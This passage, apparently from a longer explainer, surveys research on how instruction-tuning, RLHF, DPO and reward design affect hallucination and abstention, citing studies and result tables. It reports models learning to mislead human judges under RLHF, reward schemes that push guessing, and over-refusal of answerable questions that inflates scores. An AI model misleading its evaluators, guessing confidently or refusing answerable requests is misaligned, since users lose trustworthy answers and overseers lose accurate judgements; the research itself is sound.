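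The ranking changed when Ouyang and colleagues also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With that instruction before the usual example questions, plain RLHF gave the fewest false answers, at 5.6%, compared with 14.8% for the largest instruction-tuned model and 39.0% for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's extra training on web text may have made it behave more like GPT-3, which also responded poorly to the instruction, with 56.2% of its answers false.

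The same project provides evidence both for and against the claim that preference-based training reduces hallucination. Models trained with RLHF made more things up than instruction-tuned models when the facts were in the prompt, but made fewer false statements about misconceptions when given an ordinary prompt. Results were mixed when the prompt asked for caution.

### Comparisons chosen for accuracy

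InstructGPT's labellers judged answers as a whole. A developer can instead build comparisons in which the preferred answer is the more accurate one.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used preference-based training to try to reduce hallucination. Their method has a model write several answers to the same prompt, splits each into claims and checks the claims. If 8 of 10 claims in one biography are supported and 5 of 10 in another, the first becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair. In one version, an automatic checker looks the claims up in Wikipedia. The other version needs no reference text and scores the claims by the model's own confidence in each.

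"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" reported that its 7-billion-parameter models had a factual error rate 58% lower than Llama 2's chat model on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Meta had already trained that chat model on more than a million human comparisons. Training on comparisons can therefore reduce factual errors considerably, but the ones Meta bought to improve general quality left many errors uncorrected.

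Both answers in such a pair come from the model being trained, so the preferred one consists of facts the model can produce. This avoids the mismatch between annotator and model that Schulman described.

The 2024 paper FLAME concludes that instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning, as ordinarily done, both encourage hallucination. Instruction-tuning does so when human-written answers contain facts the model doesn't know, and reinforcement learning does so because the usual rewards favour long, detailed answers. For requests that call for facts, the FLAME method replaces the human-written demonstrations with answers the base model generates from its own knowledge. It then adds comparisons based on factual accuracy to the usual ones about following instructions, and trains on both with DPO.

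The first half of that remedy resembles Recall Rewrite, except that the base model supplies the answer instead of checking someone else's. The second half addresses a problem that editing demonstrations can't fix, because even a model trained on perfectly matched demonstrations may learn to pad its answers if labellers reward padding.

Teaching a model to abstain requires a different kind of comparison, in which the right answer should beat "I don't know" when the model knows the answer, and "I don't know" should beat a guess when it doesn't. Cheng, Sun and colleagues compared ways of teaching this in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), using general knowledge questions sorted by whether a Llama 2 chat model could answer them. Instruction-tuning taught the model to refuse, but the model also refused questions it could have answered. Preference-based training, including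 DPO and PPO, reduced these unnecessary refusals.

The gradient rule from the three-answer example suggests why. Training on a demonstration of "I don't know" raises the score of refusing that question, and the change spreads to other questions because they all share the same parameters. A comparison in which a right answer beats a refusal directly counteracts this spread. But a person or program still has to find out which questions the model can answer correctly before building the pairs.

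### What ordinary preferences reward

In most preference data, labellers instead choose the answer they like. Guessing is worthwhile when a scorer misses most errors, according to the threshold worked out earlier. Kang and colleagues' experiments also showed that a reward model can learn to overrate claims it cannot recognise.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, tested how training on general-purpose preferences affects several aspects of trustworthiness. The researchers trained open models on a widely used public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaged over the models and two kinds of preference-based training, truthfulness fell by about 25%, although the models improved on a test of ethical judgement. The models learned what the comparisons covered, which didn't include accuracy about common misconceptions.

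A stronger claim is that RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who judge them. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues argued this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They trained models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs.

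Other researchers who set out to build on this work found serious faults in its code. The training run cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the model, Llama 2, could process 4,096. In most cases, the text that was left didn't contain the answer. The reward model was not given the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. Training under these conditions could make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. When the researchers re-ran the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

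They then repeated one of the story experiments, giving both models the full text. They also switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason step by step. This time accuracy rose along with the reward.

However, the repair doesn't prove that the missing text caused the original result. When the critics cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower, yet it still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning may also have mattered. The critics also tested only one of the two reward models used for the stories and didn't repeat the human judgements. The fault was milder in the programming task, where the length limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

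The original authors replied that cutting texts is common when computing power is limited, and that they had hidden the story on purpose to imitate people with no time to check a long document. The critics pointed out that the paper hadn't mentioned either practice.

The remaining finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Rewarding approval can produce persuasive wrong answers if neither the model nor the scorer can see the evidence. Withholding the evidence is unrealistic when training a model on a story that would fit in its prompt. But a labeller judging an obscure claim without a source is in a similar position, so the experiment may be more relevant to hallucination from memory than to the reading task it used. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much misleading behaviour appears in ordinary RLHF.

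### RLHF and other methods on the same questions

A more direct comparison comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in several ways on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. In half the tests the model answered from memory, and in the other half the prompt included retrieved documents. These are averages over the four sets, and the model abstained on the remaining questions:

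| Further training | Wrong, from memory | Right, from memory | Wrong, with documents | Right, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| Instruction-tuning | 75.2% | 24.8% | 58.9% | 41.1% |
| Instruction-tuning with "I don't know" (R-Tuning) | 33.5% | 19.9% | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| RLHF | 57.8% | 20.7% | 49.6% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
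| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 20.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 44.4% |

RLHF led to far fewer wrong answers than plain instruction-tuning, by 17 points from memory and 9 with documents. But compared with the model before any further training, it made things slightly worse from memory and slightly better with documents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with changes of only about a point either way. Whether RLHF reduces hallucination therefore depends on what it is compared with. (The untrained row is itself a finished assistant, which Meta had already put through its own post-training.)

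RLHF's benefit also did not carry over to Natural Questions. When Llama answered from memory, RLHF lowered its rate of wrong answers on CRAG, the source of the training questions, from 44.5% to 35.3%. On Natural Questions, it raised that rate from 49.2% to 60.8% and cut the rate of right answers from 43.9% to 23.3%. Training on different preference comparisons might have produced a better result, so this is evidence about only one RLHF run.

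The figures for plain instruction-tuning appear to confirm Schulman's argument. The demonstrations gave the correct answer to every question, whether or not the model knew it, and the model stopped abstaining altogether. Wei and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is training on answers the model didn't know.

It isn't the whole cause, though. Training on the demonstrations, which were bare answers, also cut the model's accuracy on school maths from 83.0% to 16.3%. Guessing about unknown facts can't explain that drop. The model probably lost the habit of reasoning before it answers. When Wei and colleagues used the same loss on reasoning the model had written itself, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know" where appropriate, maths accuracy stayed at 79.5%. The rate of wrong answers from memory was 56.8%, close to where it had started.

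R-Tuning cut wrong answers by training the model to say "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer. The researchers classed a question as unknown if none of 256 sampled answers was right. But the model then refused too often, as it had for Cheng and colleagues, and declined 91.3% of the school maths problems.

### How a third score changes the training

TruthRL is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, not preference-based training, because another language model judges each answer against a known correct one. Its main change is to the scoring, which gives a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The simpler version gives an abstention −1, the same as a wrong answer.

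Both versions use GRPO, and divide each reward's difference from the average for the question by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model gives four answers, one of which is "I don't know". This table shows how hard training pushes that answer, with a positive number making it more likely:

| The other three answers | Push with two-valued reward | Push with three-valued reward |
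|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| One right, two wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| All right | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The two-valued reward never encourages abstaining. It scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so training discourages abstaining whenever another attempt at the question succeeds. The three-valued reward encourages abstaining when the model mostly fails at a question and discourages it when the model mostly succeeds. The model's own attempts at each question show what it knows, so no one has to find this out in advance.

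During training, the two-valued reward soon drove abstention almost to zero. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) similarly reports that models refused less often after reinforcement learning. The model learns to guess even though the scorer can recognise every wrong answer, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. This problem is different from labellers' preference for confident prose.

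The starting model had some ability to recognise its limits. When Wei and colleagues sampled more answers to each question and took the most common one, this model became more accurate, abstained more and hallucinated less. That ability largely disappeared after plain instruction-tuning or reinforcement learning with a two-valued reward.

On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. The instruction-tuned model and the one trained with the two-valued reward were wrong on nearly all of them. TruthRL also made fewer errors on questions that are easy to guess at because they name the options, such as which of two things is larger. It got 16.5% of these wrong, compared with 39.8% before training and 43.7% for R-Tuning. Unlike R-Tuning, it did not make the model worse at school maths, where it answered 84.6%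 of questions correctly and declined only 2.7%.

The researchers also tried giving abstentions a small penalty or a small bonus. As with TIAR's reward, answering pays when the model's confidence is above (1 + a)/2, where a is the reward for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, Llama's results followed that threshold:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
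| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it gives the best truthfulness score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score counts abstentions as zero, just as the neutral reward does, so it favours a model trained with that reward. The best choice of reward depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user. If it is worth half a point, the model trained with the bonus scores higher, by 51.6 to 49.2.

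They also tested whether it helps for the reward to take into account which questions the model can't answer. With the two-valued reward, giving full marks for abstaining on those questions cut the average rate of wrong answers on the four sets with documents from 47.7% to 38.3%. With the three-valued reward it didn't help. The researchers think this is because they measured the model's knowledge only once, before training, and that knowledge changed during training. Edited demonstrations have the same weakness, since they also rely on a single measurement.

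### Short answers, long answers and refusals

Even a small reward for refusing can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the Self-Instruct group) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model is more than 10% confident, so the scheme still allows a lot of guessing.

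They trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on general knowledge questions, maths problems and requests for longer answers. A quarter of the maths problems had no solution. Results on short factual questions were:

| | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33.7% | 65.9% | 2.7% | 70.6% |
| After | 41.2% | 18.8% | 0.7% | 5.0% |

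On TriviaQA, the model gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones. On SimpleQA, it almost stopped answering. This was sensible under the scoring, because answering improves the expected score only when accuracy is above 10%, and the model had been right on fewer than 4% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. Its refusals of unanswerable maths problems rose from 5.5% to 78.1%, but that test included no solvable problems, so it didn't measure whether the model also began to refuse those. Scores on two sets of competition maths fell from 62.5% to 55.0% and from 50.0% to 43.3%, while the other model in the study improved on both. Wang and colleagues suspect that their maths data was worse than the data Qwen's developers had used.

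The model learned to refuse much faster than it learned to answer correctly. In the other model, MiMo-7B, wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped early and levelled off before accuracy began to climb steadily. A developer who looks only at the hallucination rate early in training could mistake more frequent refusals for better knowledge.

Longer answers are harder to score because they mix true and false claims. Wang and colleagues used another language model to split each answer into claims and check them against documents, and gave the main reward only if every claim was supported. This strongly favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 14 claims is entirely right 49% of the time, and one with six is entirely right 74% of the time. To offset the advantage of short answers, they subtracted up to 0.2 points from answers with little detail.

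The answers still became much shorter. The researchers first compared three ways of treating the model's reasoning. Checking every claim in it was expensive and gave uneven results, so their main results cover only the other two, in which they scored either the final answer alone or a summary of the reasoning. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the following for Qwen3-4B:

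| Claims per answer | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | LongFact, true | LongFact, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8 | 11.8 | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| Final answer scored | 2.7 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| Reasoning summary scored | 6.1 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 0.4 |

LongFact tests long factual answers on a range of subjects. When only the final answer was scored, the model lost about half its true claims on both tests, a trade-off much like Recall Rewrite's. On LongFact, where the model had been mostly right, it lost more than nine true claims per answer and made about two fewer false ones. When the reasoning summary was scored, the biographies had more true claims and far fewer false ones, so losing true claims isn't inevitable. But MiMo-7B showed no such gain on biographies, and each test used only 100 prompts.

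The paper's main accuracy measure counts a long answer as correct only if every claim is right, but it also counts a refusal as correct. Qwen3-4B's score for biographies rose from 5% to 44% on this measure, but a human count found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the requests. Most of the improvement may therefore come from refusals.

Labellers in preference-based training could also penalise an invented fact more heavily than a missing one. This is harder to do with comparisons, because an ordinary comparison records only which answer the labeller preferred. Preferring "I don't know" to a wrong answer counts the same as preferring a smooth sentence to a slightly clumsy one.

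### What finished models' hallucination rates can show

Developers and independent testers usually publish hallucination rates for the assistant after all stages of training. In a September 2025 summary for OpenAI, for example, Kalai and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models. Their comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini on SimpleQA showed how much two models from one company can differ in how often they guess, but it couldn't show whether the difference came from demonstrations, preferences, checkable rewards or the original training.

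Wang and colleagues started from two finished reasoning models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Their accuracy on SimpleQA was similarly low, at 1.9% for MiMo-7B and 2.7% for Qwen3-4B. But MiMo-7B gave wrong answers to 51.1% of the questions and Qwen3-4B to 70.6%, because MiMo-7B abstained nearly twice as often. On unanswerable maths problems, MiMo-7B refused 40.6% of the time and Qwen3-4B 5.5%. The two companies used different pretraining text, demonstrations and rewards, any of which could explain the gap.

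To separate the effects of the training stages, researchers need to test the same model after each stage, with the same questions, prompt and treatment of refusals. OpenAI's 2022 table came close, but only for closed-domain tasks. Open projects such as *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* publish the intermediate versions of their models, so outside researchers can run the test.

Goldberg pointed out that if instruction-tuning has removed every "I don't know" from a model's answers, later reinforcement learning has no abstentions to reward. In that case, a rise in hallucination measured after reinforcement learning could come from instruction-tuning.
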